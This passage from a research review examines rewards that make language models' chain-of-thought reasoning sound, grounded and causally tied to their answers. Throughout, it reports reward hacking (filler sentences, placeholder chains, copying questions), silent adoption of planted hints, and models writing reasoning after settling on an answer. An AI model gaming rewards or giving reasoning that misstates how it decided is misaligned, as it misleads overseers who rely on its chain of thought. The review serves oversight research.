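The proposed remedy is for Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a 10-point rubric for each problem. The rubric must accept any valid method and reward specific actions. The model is given a worked example in which the task is to prove that four points form a square. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal loses marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. A jump to the answer without a derivation also loses marks.

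Gemini then scores sample solutions against the rubrics, and a smaller Qwen model learns to reproduce those scores. If Gemini gave a solution $s$ points and the Qwen model predicts $\hat{s}$, the Qwen model's training reward is $1 - |\hat{s} - s|/10$. Once trained, the Qwen model scores each solution using the problem and its rubric, and that score divided by 10 becomes the reward for the model that solves the problems. This reward replaces the outcome reward entirely.

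The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems with each reward. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of 1,024 samples had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. By this standard, the outcome-trained model solved 26.7% of the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and the rubric-trained model solved 62.6%. When only the answer had to be right, the figures were 57.9% and 83.9%, so rubric training also improved the answers.

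Across the benchmarks, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more checking. On the problem with the six rounds, the rubric-trained model recognised that two rounds cancel out, but wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while verifying its answer.

The scorer made many mistakes. Even among solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% were false positives. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training and judged the results, so a bias in Gemini could have inflated the gain. When people checked a sample of its verdicts, they found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. But their labels suggest a smaller overall improvement than the fall in Miracle Steps. These reviewers rejected the reasoning in 152 of 403 right answers from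 the outcome-trained model (38%) and in 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained one (33%). The researchers collected the labels to test the judge, so they allow only a rough comparison of the two models.

The frequency of false positives depends on how they are defined. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' solutions to the MATH-500 benchmark with reference solutions and found that unsound reasoning with a right answer, or sound reasoning with a wrong one, was extremely rare. But MATH-500 is easier than AIME, and a check against a reference solution may accept a division by $x$ that a strict annotator would mark as a gap. The case for process rewards in mathematics is therefore stronger for hard problems and for uses that need rigorous proofs.

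### Checking steps against the evidence

Two papers from 2026 apply process rewards to questions that come with supporting documents, and both call their method FaithRL. In both, a "faithful" step is one that the documents support, a property this report calls grounding.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization*, wanted a model to use the right evidence and to refuse when the evidence is missing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, some of which lack a needed document. The outcome part of their reward depends on the untrained model's share of correct responses, $x_0$, and of wrong answers, $y_0$:

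$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{for a right answer, or a refusal when the evidence is missing} \\ 0 & \text{for refusing a question that has an answer} \\ -x_0 & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

If a question has an answer and the model is right with probability $p$, answering raises the expected reward only when $p\,y_0 > (1-p)\,x_0$, or $p > x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. On MuSiQue, Qwen began with 59.2% correct responses ($x_0$) and 16.3% wrong answers ($y_0$). At those rates, it should answer only if it is more than 78% sure.

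The process part changes how GRPO distributes the reward over the sentences of the chain of thought. A larger Llama model checks each sentence against the evidence listed in the dataset and returns $V=1$ if the evidence supports it and $V=0$ if not. The update for that sentence is then multiplied by

$$M = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the output's advantage is positive} \\ 1-V & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

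Training reinforces only the supported sentences in a good output and discourages only the unsupported sentences in a bad one. The paper also tested softer versions, in which the other sentences keep part of their update, but the strict version worked best.

During training, the share of supported steps in Qwen's reasoning rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully improve it. The effect on answers was mixed. The table shows averages across three datasets, in per cent.

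| | Llama, GRPO | Llama, FaithRL | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, including correct refusals | 80.7 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Wrong answers | 16.1 | 9.8 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Correct when the question has an answer | 80.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 70.7 |
| Correct refusals when evidence is missing | 81.1 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 94.1 |

FaithRL roughly halved Qwen's wrong answers, but both models answered fewer answerable questions correctly than after GRPO. All of Llama's gain in correct responses came from better refusals. Much of the change came from the outcome part of FaithRL. For Qwen, that part alone cut wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%, whereas the sentence filter alone cut them only to 12.0% and lowered correct responses by five points. The two together did better than either alone, so the filter did contribute.

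Gui and colleagues also tested Qwen on mathematics, which was not in its training data, using the reference solution as the evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the FaithRL version answered 86.9% correctly and the GRPO version 72.3%. The FaithRL version also had a higher share of supported steps, at 74.1% against 67.5%. These results are better evidence of a general improvement than those on the document questions, because the model could not have gained by refusing.

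The other FaithRL addresses very small reasoning models, which often misread the text they work from. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model questions about news articles. An automatic judge found that 67.4% of its answers had support in the article, but only 6% of its chains of thought were free of unsupported sentences. Some of those sentences had little to do with the answer, but even when the researchers kept only the sentences that mattered most to it, just 39% of the chains were free of unsupported sentences.

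Their reward scores each sentence with HHEM-2.1, a small model that detects claims a text does not support. With the paper's limits on penalties applied, a sentence in the chain of thought receives

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong or the passage does not support the sentence} \\ \max(0,\,1 - R_{\text{inf}}) - R_{\text{rep}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The two penalties prevent a form of reward hacking. When it was rewarded only for supported sentences, the model learned to write accurate sentences that added nothing. The penalty $R_{\text{inf}}$ grows by 0.2 each time the model restates the same earlier sentence in similar words, and $R_{\text{rep}}$ penalises literal repetition.

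The method also uses truncated resampling. When HHEM finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the chain of thought just before it and has the model continue from there. The original and the new version share the same opening and differ only after the cut. If their rewards are $R$ and $R'$, the shared opening gets $(R+R')/2$ on average, the original continuation falls below that by $(R'-R)/2$, and the new one rises above it by the same amount. If the original scores −1 and the new version +1, the opening averages 0, and the difference in reward applies only to the text from the unsupported sentence onward.

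Nie and colleagues trained three models and tested them on five sets of questions. The table gives the average answer score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, followed by the percentage of answers that the passage supports.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 44.9 / 66.2 | 38.7 / 77.3 | 62.3 / 79.8 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 60.2 / 81.3 | 63.7 / 80.0 | 65.1 / 83.5 |
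| Qwen3, 1.7B | 69.3 / 90.1 | 69.9 / 81.8 | 73.7 / 91.5 |

GRPO made the DeepSeek model's answers worse than before training, so it may have been a weak baseline. FaithRL beat the best rival method for each model by an average of about 4.4 points in answer score and 1.3 points in support. The reasoning improved more. In the DeepSeek model's correct responses to the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences dropped from 21.0% to 7.5%. When training rewarded only the outcome, the same model's answers became better supported, but its chains of thought became less well supported.

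The sentence reward did not achieve this alone. Without resampling, the passage supported only 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers, barely more than before training and ten points less than with GRPO. In both FaithRL methods, the step score had to be combined with another part of the training.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether false positives lead to later errors. They took responses that had a right answer but an unsupported sentence in the reasoning, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the point the model had misread. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these questions and the larger Qwen model to 49%. These rates are high by design, because for each response the researchers kept whichever of five questions caused the most errors. The results still show that the misreadings were real and could cause errors on other questions. After training with their method,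 the passage supported 65.5% of the DeepSeek model's answers to such questions, compared with 52.9% after GRPO.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

False positives are more common when the answer is easy to guess. A reward model that picks the better of two responses would be right half the time by guessing. In such comparisons, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models gave a flawed critique with the right verdict at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model's errors also affect other models, because developers use its verdicts to train them.

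Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this problem in 19 language models. They took experts' comparisons of two responses, split the experts' explanations into separate points, and asked each model to give its own verdict and list its reasons. Another model matched those reasons to the experts' points, using each reason at most once. A model's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that its reasons match.

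In one comparison, the user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B because response A broke the limit, left out the product's name and used hashtags, though they noted that B had dropped a required phrase. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and identified three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but it identified none of the four points and instead praised B's emojis and its heading "Under 100 Characters". Across the whole test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

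To train a better judge, Wang and colleagues multiply the outcome reward by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k).$$

$|H|$ is the number of expert points, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of matches among the first $k$ reasons. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match. The score is then $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$ if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right verdict also scores 0 if none of the reasons match.

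Compared with training on verdicts alone, this reward raised accuracy by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, two tests of reward models. It also raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered it. Using the judge to train another model improved that model's creative writing by 7% on a standard benchmark. The result supports the claim that process rewards help a model generalise. However, the method required human explanations for every training example, and a judge that learns to list the experts' reasons may not have used them to reach its verdict.

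A reward for grounding can cause trouble of its own if the documents mislead. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give the example of a document that correctly dates the publication of Orwell's *1984* to 1949. An answer that says he wrote it in 1949 seems to have the document's support, but he wrote it in 1948. Their reward model therefore judges each sentence of an answer in order: whether the documents support it, what follows from that, and whether the sentence is true. After supervised training on human labels, reinforcement learning rewards sentence $k$ of answer $i$ with

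$$r_{i,k} = c(i,k) + 0.5\, f(i,k),$$

where $c$ scores the judgement about truth and $f$ the judgement about support.

The paper compared several mixes of these rewards. Reinforcement learning on $c$ alone made the model worse than it was after supervised training at both spotting false sentences and identifying the worst of several answers. Adding $f$ improved only its ability to identify the worst answer. The model beat the supervised version at both tasks only when it also received a bonus for catching a false sentence and a penalty for missing one. About 87% of the sentences in the data were true, so without the bonus a model could score well by calling nearly everything true.

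The final gain was small. The detection rate for the worst answer rose from 36.4% to 36.9%, and the score for false sentences rose from 0.338 to 0.345. Ma and colleagues did not report a version with the bonus but without $f$, so it is unclear how much grounding contributed to the final result.

### Sound steps and real reasons

These methods can make reasoning more sound or better grounded, but such reasoning can still be unfaithful. In the earlier example of the patient's chart, a model could copy the diagnosis from the colleague's note and justify it with a real shadow on the X-ray. Its response would pass an evidence check and score well under a rubric. If the note is correct, the model earns a process reward for justifying a copied answer well. A learned scorer may even give a polished shortcut a higher score than a clumsy derivation.

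Checking steps against the documents could also discourage disclosure. A sentence such as "I chose pneumonia because my colleague suggested it" gives the real reason, but if the colleague's note is not part of the approved evidence, either version of FaithRL would probably treat the sentence as unsupported. The model would then score better by leaving it out.

Unsound reasoning can also be faithful. The model that undid two rounds but counted six did get its answer from the steps it wrote. Penalising that solution helps the model's mathematics but does not make its chain of thought a more accurate record of how it reached the answer. Miracle Steps are the type of false positive most likely to be unfaithful, since the answer seems to come from memory while the text suggests a derivation. Rubric training reduced them by 71%, but the model may have learned either to derive those answers or to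 fill the gap with plausible steps. We cannot tell which by counting the gaps that remain.

Supporters of process rewards can partly answer this with the argument from difficulty. Even if a model remembers the answer to a hard competition problem, it still has to work out a valid proof in the text to satisfy a strict rubric. This does not hold for multiple-choice questions, where a model can argue plausibly for almost any option, as Anthropic's model did on the cancer question.

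Higher accuracy does not prove better reasoning either. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked above 70%, close to the 75% it reached when rewarded for correct answers. The phrases may have prompted the model to use skills it already had.

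Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5 models could often complete problems from MATH-500 after reading only the first part. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorised, accurate rewards produced steady gains, but random and wrong rewards did not. The study did not test rewards for reasoning phrases, so this explanation of that result is plausible but unproven.

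The same doubt applies to the accuracy gains from rubric rewards, which also come from Qwen models and public benchmarks. Memorized answers are a less convincing explanation for the increase in solutions with accepted reasoning, because those solutions count only if the derivation is accepted too.

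## The case for rewarding answers that depend on the reasoning

A process reward can make every step valid without ensuring that the answer came from those steps, so supporters of dependence rewards want to score that link. A chain of thought can help an auditor learn how the model reached its answer only if the answer depends on that text. An experimenter can test this by cutting the chain of thought short, shuffling it or handing it to another model, then checking what happens to the answer. Nobody has to judge whether the reasoning looks honest or well written, so polish alone should not raise the reward.

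Three papers from 2026 base training rewards on interventions of this kind. Other researchers reward the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, or restrict the direct path from the prompt to the answer during training.

### Cutting the chain of thought short

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a group at Stanford measured dependence by making a model answer early. Suppose a chain of thought has $T$ tokens and leads to the answer $y$. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives to $y$ if it must answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after the whole chain. Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, is the average distance between the two:

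$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, $y$ or anything else. If $m$ is the average of $p$ and $r$, then

$$\text{JS}(p, r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \text{KL}(r\,\|\,m)\big], \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = p \ln\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m}.$$

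The divergence ranges from 0, when the two probabilities are equal, to $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

Suppose the answer has probability 0.1 after each of the first three tokens in a chain and 0.9 after the fourth and last. For each of the first three, $m$ is 0.5 and the divergence from the final value is 0.368 nats. For the last, the divergence is 0. The average is about 0.28 nats, so the answer depended heavily on the text. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, every term is 0, and the model would have given the same answer without writing anything.

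A chain of thought can determine the answer and still be too vague for a reader to follow. The paper's other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests for this. A program deletes the answer from the chain of thought, and a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then answers twice from the remaining reasoning, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The researchers point out that the test is permissive, because a chain can pass with steps missing.

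Qwen2.5-3B was trained with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, one task at a time. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. The final CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, as its whole chain of thought.

These puzzles may not need written reasoning. To check, the researchers trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one that did not. Where either score was higher, reasoning added 18 points of accuracy. Results on competition mathematics support the same explanation. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, outcome training alone raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42,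 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds the same pattern without any training. Its experiments damaged the written reasoning and had models continue from it. On easy questions the models still answered correctly, but on hard ones they followed the damaged text to a wrong answer. Across 28,584 continuations, how hard the task was for the model accounted for 98.8% of the variation the analysis could explain, and the type of damage for 0.8%. Studies that disagree about whether reasoning matters to the answer may therefore have tested questions of different difficulty. Reasoning-specific training partly offset the effect of difficulty in a distilled DeepSeek model, so the pattern also depends on how a model was trained.

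### Two ways to raise dependence

The Stanford group tried two remedies. One was to show the model good reasoning before ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had o3-mini write explanations as if for a student. They then trained Qwen to imitate the explanations but not the final answers, so that it would learn how to work through the tasks rather than memorize solutions.

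| Explanations shown | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the explanations and finished at roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets. On these tasks, the outcome reward seems to have had no useful reasoning to reinforce without the explanations.

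The other remedy needs no explanations. It adds one of the scores to the outcome reward:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

To save computation, the training version of CIR cuts the chain at ten points instead of at every token. With a weight of 1, each reward raised its own score and generally the other one too, while final accuracy stayed close to what outcome training achieved. Three more runs with the CIR reward gave the same result, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but SR still improved when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring the chains.

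Neither score measures whether the reasoning is sound, as the chains printed in the paper show. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with CIR wrote two long lists of three-digit numbers with no visible connection to the string, then answered 557. On the same task, the model trained with SR took a sensible approach, counting the swaps for each of the two possible patterns, but it got 10 both times and then answered −1.

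The MATH example asks for the area where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3-|x|$, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and so an area of 4.5. After outcome training, the model described the region as a triangle with base 6 and height 1.5. The region is not a triangle, but a triangle with those dimensions also has an area of 4.5. An answer can depend entirely on wrong reasoning and still be right by luck, so a dependence reward does not replace the process rewards of the previous section.

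### Scrambling the steps

Cutting a chain of thought also removes information from it. A high CIR might mean that the model used the reasoning, or only that the removed part contained something the model needed to read, such as the answer. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps every step and changes the order. If the answer follows from an argument, the same steps in the wrong order should support it less well.

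Their program treats each line of the chain of thought as a step and draws random orders until it finds one sufficiently unlike the original. It makes two such scrambled versions. A frozen copy of the model from before training then reads the question with each version, and the program records how probable this copy finds the trained model's answer. If $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the original chain $s$, and $\tilde{s}^{(1)}$ and $\tilde{s}^{(2)}$ are the scrambled chains, the score is

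$$F = \ell(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(\tilde{s}^{(1)}) + \ell(\tilde{s}^{(2)})\big].$$

For example, log-probabilities of −0.1 for the original and −0.9 and −1.1 for the scrambled versions give a score of 0.9.

Scores vary widely between questions, so the reward uses only the ranking of right answers within each GRPO group. The lowest-ranked right answer loses 0.3 and the highest gains 0.3. With five right answers, the total rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3, while every wrong answer gets 0. In a comparison that gave this reward a larger weight, ranking led to an average accuracy of 39.8% on unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 34.5% for the raw score and 38.0% for outcome training. However, ranking spreads the rewards just as widely when the chains barely differ.

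Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on one type of logic problem and one type of number puzzle, then tested it on five types it had not trained on. For comparison, they trained other copies with older measures as the added reward. Early Answering cuts the chain of reasoning short and Adding Mistakes inserts an error into it, and both check whether the answer changes. They also ran the hint test on questions the model had answered correctly, using hints that named a wrong answer. The table gives the disclosure rates according to a judge model and a stricter keyword rule.

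| Added to the outcome reward | Disclosure, judge | Disclosure, keywords | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 20.2% | 12.1% | 37.0% |
| Nothing | 18.8% | 13.3% | 41.8% |
| Early Answering | 4.8% | 2.7% | 34.2% |
| CIR | 10.7% | 7.2% | 34.2% |
| Adding Mistakes | 16.1% | 10.6% | 43.0% |
| SR | 13.3% | 8.3% | 43.8% |
| CRoS | 34.0% | 26.0% | 46.8% |

CRoS was the only reward that clearly raised disclosure above the untrained model's level. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its written reasoning to decide will also write down a hint that affects the decision. In one question, about the probability of two heads in six coin flips, a false metadata tag lists 0.24609375. The CRoS model computed the correct value, 0.234375, then wrote that the metadata gave another answer and that it would recalculate to match. The Adding Mistakes model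 wrote the correct product, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but put the hinted number after the equals sign.

Both models gave the wrong answer, though, and across the tests the CRoS model followed hints most often. Its rate of sycophancy, or how often it adopted the hinted answer, was 21.8%, compared with 10.6% before training and 13.9% after outcome training. Multiplying these rates by the share of cases in which the model didn't disclose the hint suggests that it silently followed a hint on roughly 8% of questions before training, 11% after outcome training and 14% after CRoS. This estimate is rough because both figures are averages over several kinds of hint. Still, silent copying seems to have increased despite the rise in disclosure, because the model copied hints so much more often. The CRoS model also refused fewer unanswerable questions. Yu and colleagues think this may be inherent in making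 answers depend on the reasoning, since whatever influences the reasoning will then influence the answer.

### Reasoning another model can finish

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) regard a chain of thought as faithful if a similarly capable model can follow it to the same answer. Their method, REMUL, trains a "speaker" model using three "listener" models from different families. Each listener receives the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the speaker's reasoning and continues from each portion without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns one point for each continuation that reaches its answer, up to nine.

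The speaker gets the full reward if all nine continuations reach its answer, even when that answer is wrong. The reward also doesn't correct for what the listeners would have answered from the question alone. On an easy question, they might all agree without the reasoning, in which case the reward doesn't measure whether their answers depend on it.

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which could already reason at length, on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They tested them on four other sets of logic and deduction problems. The table averages Qwen's results over the four sets. For the truncation score, the researchers made the model answer after each fifth of its reasoning, and a higher score means it needed more of the text to answer correctly. The mistake score works the same way, but with errors inserted into the reasoning.

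| Training | Accuracy | Disclosure | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Answer reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reward for mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The listener reward improved every measure of reasoning but lowered accuracy, and the answer reward did the reverse. Adding the two together gave worse reasoning than the listener reward alone and lower accuracy than the answer reward alone. During training with the combined reward, agreement among the listeners rose slowly and the share of right answers stagnated. REMUL therefore trains the speaker on the listener reward alone, then teaches it the right answers by imitation in a second stage. The update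 in that stage is computed only on the answer tokens, so that it does not directly reshape the reasoning.

This recovered most of the accuracy. The paper reports that REMUL gained 1.8 points over the untrained model for Qwen and 1.5 for Phi-4. But compared with the answer reward alone, REMUL was still about 1 point behind for Qwen and 1.5 for Phi-4.

The gains in disclosure are also small. The hint was a user's remark that named the correct answer, and the model counted as acknowledging it if its response matched a keyword list that included "You think" and "I agree". On the smallest test set, Qwen's disclosure rate rose from 56.7% (34 of 60 changed answers) to 59.3% (35 of 59). A similar rise on the largest set, which had more than 1,200 changed answers, is stronger evidence. Qwen also followed the hint slightly more often after REMUL, on 41.8% of questions, up from 38.6%. By the same rough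 multiplication as above, it followed the hint without disclosing it on about 13% of questions both before and after REMUL.

A model that answers fewer questions correctly at every truncation point would get a higher truncation score without depending more on its text. That could account for part of the difference between the listener reward and the answer reward. It can't account for the results of REMUL, which raised both accuracy and the score, or of the reward for mentioning hints, which lowered both. So a model can learn to mention hints far more often while its answers come to depend less on what it writes.

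The results also depended on the choice of listeners and the training problems. On the two test sets where the researchers compared listeners, using three copies of Qwen kept the accuracy gain but led to less disclosure than using three different models. With a single listener picked at random, accuracy fell below the untrained model's on both sets, and disclosure hardly changed on average. Training on problems like those in one of the tests raised accuracy on that test from 77.3% to 83.0% but lowered disclosure below the untrained model's level.

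### Does dependence cost accuracy?

At first glance, the Stanford group and Yu and colleagues found that a model's answers can be made to depend more on its reasoning without a tradeoff, while Sivakumaran and colleagues found a tradeoff. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the rewards treat wrong answers.

REMUL's combined reward gives 3 points for a right answer and up to 9 more for listeners' continuations that reproduce the answer. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reproduce therefore scores 9, while a right answer that only five reproduce scores 8, so training would favor the wrong one. CRoS prevents this by giving wrong answers nothing for their reasoning and even the worst-ranked right answer 0.7. The Stanford group did reward wrong answers that depended on the reasoning, but CIR cannot exceed 0.69, so a fully correct answer always scored higher. The starting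 models also differed. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus had already learned to reason, so they had less accuracy to gain and more to lose.

The claim that dependence does not reduce accuracy is weaker than it looks, because the Stanford group tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on. When Yu and colleagues added CIR to the outcome reward for Gemma, accuracy fell by only 2 points on familiar puzzles but from 41.8% to 34.2% on unfamiliar ones, below the untrained model's 37.0%. The gap was as large when they repeated the test with five times as many problems. They gave the CIR reward only for right answers, so competition with wrong answers cannot have caused the drop.

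Shorter reasoning may partly explain CIR's lower accuracy. The CIR model's chains of thought averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 after outcome training and 1,762 after CRoS. A judge model rated only 31% of its steps as informative, compared with 52% after outcome training. But length isn't the whole explanation, because combining CIR with SR lengthened the chains to 1,376 tokens and brought accuracy only to 38.2%. The choice of training puzzles also made a large difference. When Yu and colleagues trained on the number puzzle alone, CIR beat outcome training on unfamiliar puzzles by 43.4% to 39.2%.

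The gain from CRoS was also smaller outside the main test. CRoS led outcome training by 5 points in the main test of 500 problems. In the larger test of 2,500, it led by 1.3 points at the same difficulty and by 1.7 on average across all difficulty levels. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the lead was 2 points at the standard difficulty. On familiar puzzles at that difficulty, CRoS and outcome training tied at 34.5%.

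The results do not show that models become less accurate just because their answers depend on their reasoning. Accuracy falls when agreement can outweigh correctness in the reward, and it can fall when the easiest way to earn the reward is to write less. CRoS avoids both problems, so it is the best evidence that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. The evidence that accuracy improves is thin and comes from two sizes of one model family.

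### An answer held back

The more serious objection is that a dependence reward can teach a model to withhold an answer it already has. In the earlier four-token chain, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the model may have worked out the answer at the fourth token, or it may have had the answer from the start and learned not to give it until then. CIR gives both the same 0.28, although in the second case the model didn't need the text to reach its answer. The trained model itself supplies the probabilities, so training can raise the score by changing how the model responds when its reasoning is cut short.

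Models sometimes hold an answer before their text reveals it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from part of the reasoning. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The second forced the model to answer immediately, as CIR does. The third was a monitoring model that read only the text so far and judged whether that text had settled on an answer. On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the first step, long before the monitor could detect an answer. On the harder GPQA Diamond, all three started with low accuracy, and for DeepSeek-R1 they then improved together.

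Boppana and colleagues subtracted the monitor's rate of improvement over the course of the text from the probe's. A difference near 0 means that the answer became predictable from the text and from the activations at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder GPQA Diamond questions the model wrote some of its reasoning after it had decided on an answer.

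Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report something similar for decisions to call a tool, such as a search engine. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the model had generated any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to push the decision the other way, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The chain of thought often contained invented reasons for the new choice rather than objections to it.

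A model could also earn a high CIR just by leaving the answer to the last line. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems and corrupted the final third. This lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 points. When Garcia first deleted only the sentence that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. When a correct solution ended with a wrong answer, models of about 7 billion parameters nearly always gave the wrong answer, though a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only about 1% of the time. Small models reading a finished solution thus rely largely on where the answer is written. When they wrote solutions themselves, they did not seem to settle on an answer early, since Garcia's probes found early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases. The danger that a model will withhold an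 answer it has already reached is therefore mainly limited to questions it finds easy.

None of the three dependence studies rules out the possibility that a model already has its answer and only delays giving it until the reasoning is written. The Stanford group's evidence gives some reason to suspect this. The sample chains from their joint-reward training come mostly from tasks with low CIR and SR, where a model trained without any reasoning had done as well as one trained with it. The model didn't need a chain of thought to answer such tasks, but the reward made its answer depend on one. It may have given up a shortcut and learned to work out the answer in writing, or it may have kept the shortcut and learned to delay its answer. SR also rose, so the text contained material leading to an answer, but a model that already had the answer could have written that material too.

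Holding back could explain what happened to Gemma under the CIR reward, but so could other things. Yu and colleagues think the model put so little into its reasoning that its answer became a guess, which would change whenever someone cut the text. This explanation fits Early Answering, which rewards any change of answer, better than it fits CIR, which gives a score of 0 to a guess that is equally likely at every cut. A short text that reveals nothing about the answer until its last words would score well on CIR.

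CRoS closes one loophole by using a frozen model to do the scoring, since training can't teach that model to withhold the answer. The score also barely changed when Yu and colleagues inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points in the chain, while the Early Answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. But the CRoS score shows only that the order of the steps matters to the frozen model reading them. The trained model, which gives the answer, might have settled on it before writing any steps. Garcia's result suggests that a model could also earn the reward with little reasoning, by naming several candidate answers and putting the chosen one last, because scrambling the chain would hide which one it chose. Nothing in the paper indicates that Gemma learned to do this.

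REMUL gives a speaker the least reason to withhold its answer, because fewer listeners will agree with a speaker that keeps its answer unclear for the first quarter of the text. It instead gives the speaker a reason to state its answer in the first line and spend the rest defending it, since the listeners would probably agree. The higher truncation scores after training suggest that Qwen did not generally do this.

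A direct test would train a model with a dependence reward, then cut off its reasoning early and compare the answer it gives with what a probe can read from its activations at the same point. If training makes the forced answers less accurate but not the probe's, the model has already computed the answer but does not give it. If both become less accurate, the model has come to rely on the written reasoning to reach its answer. None of the three studies used probes in this way.

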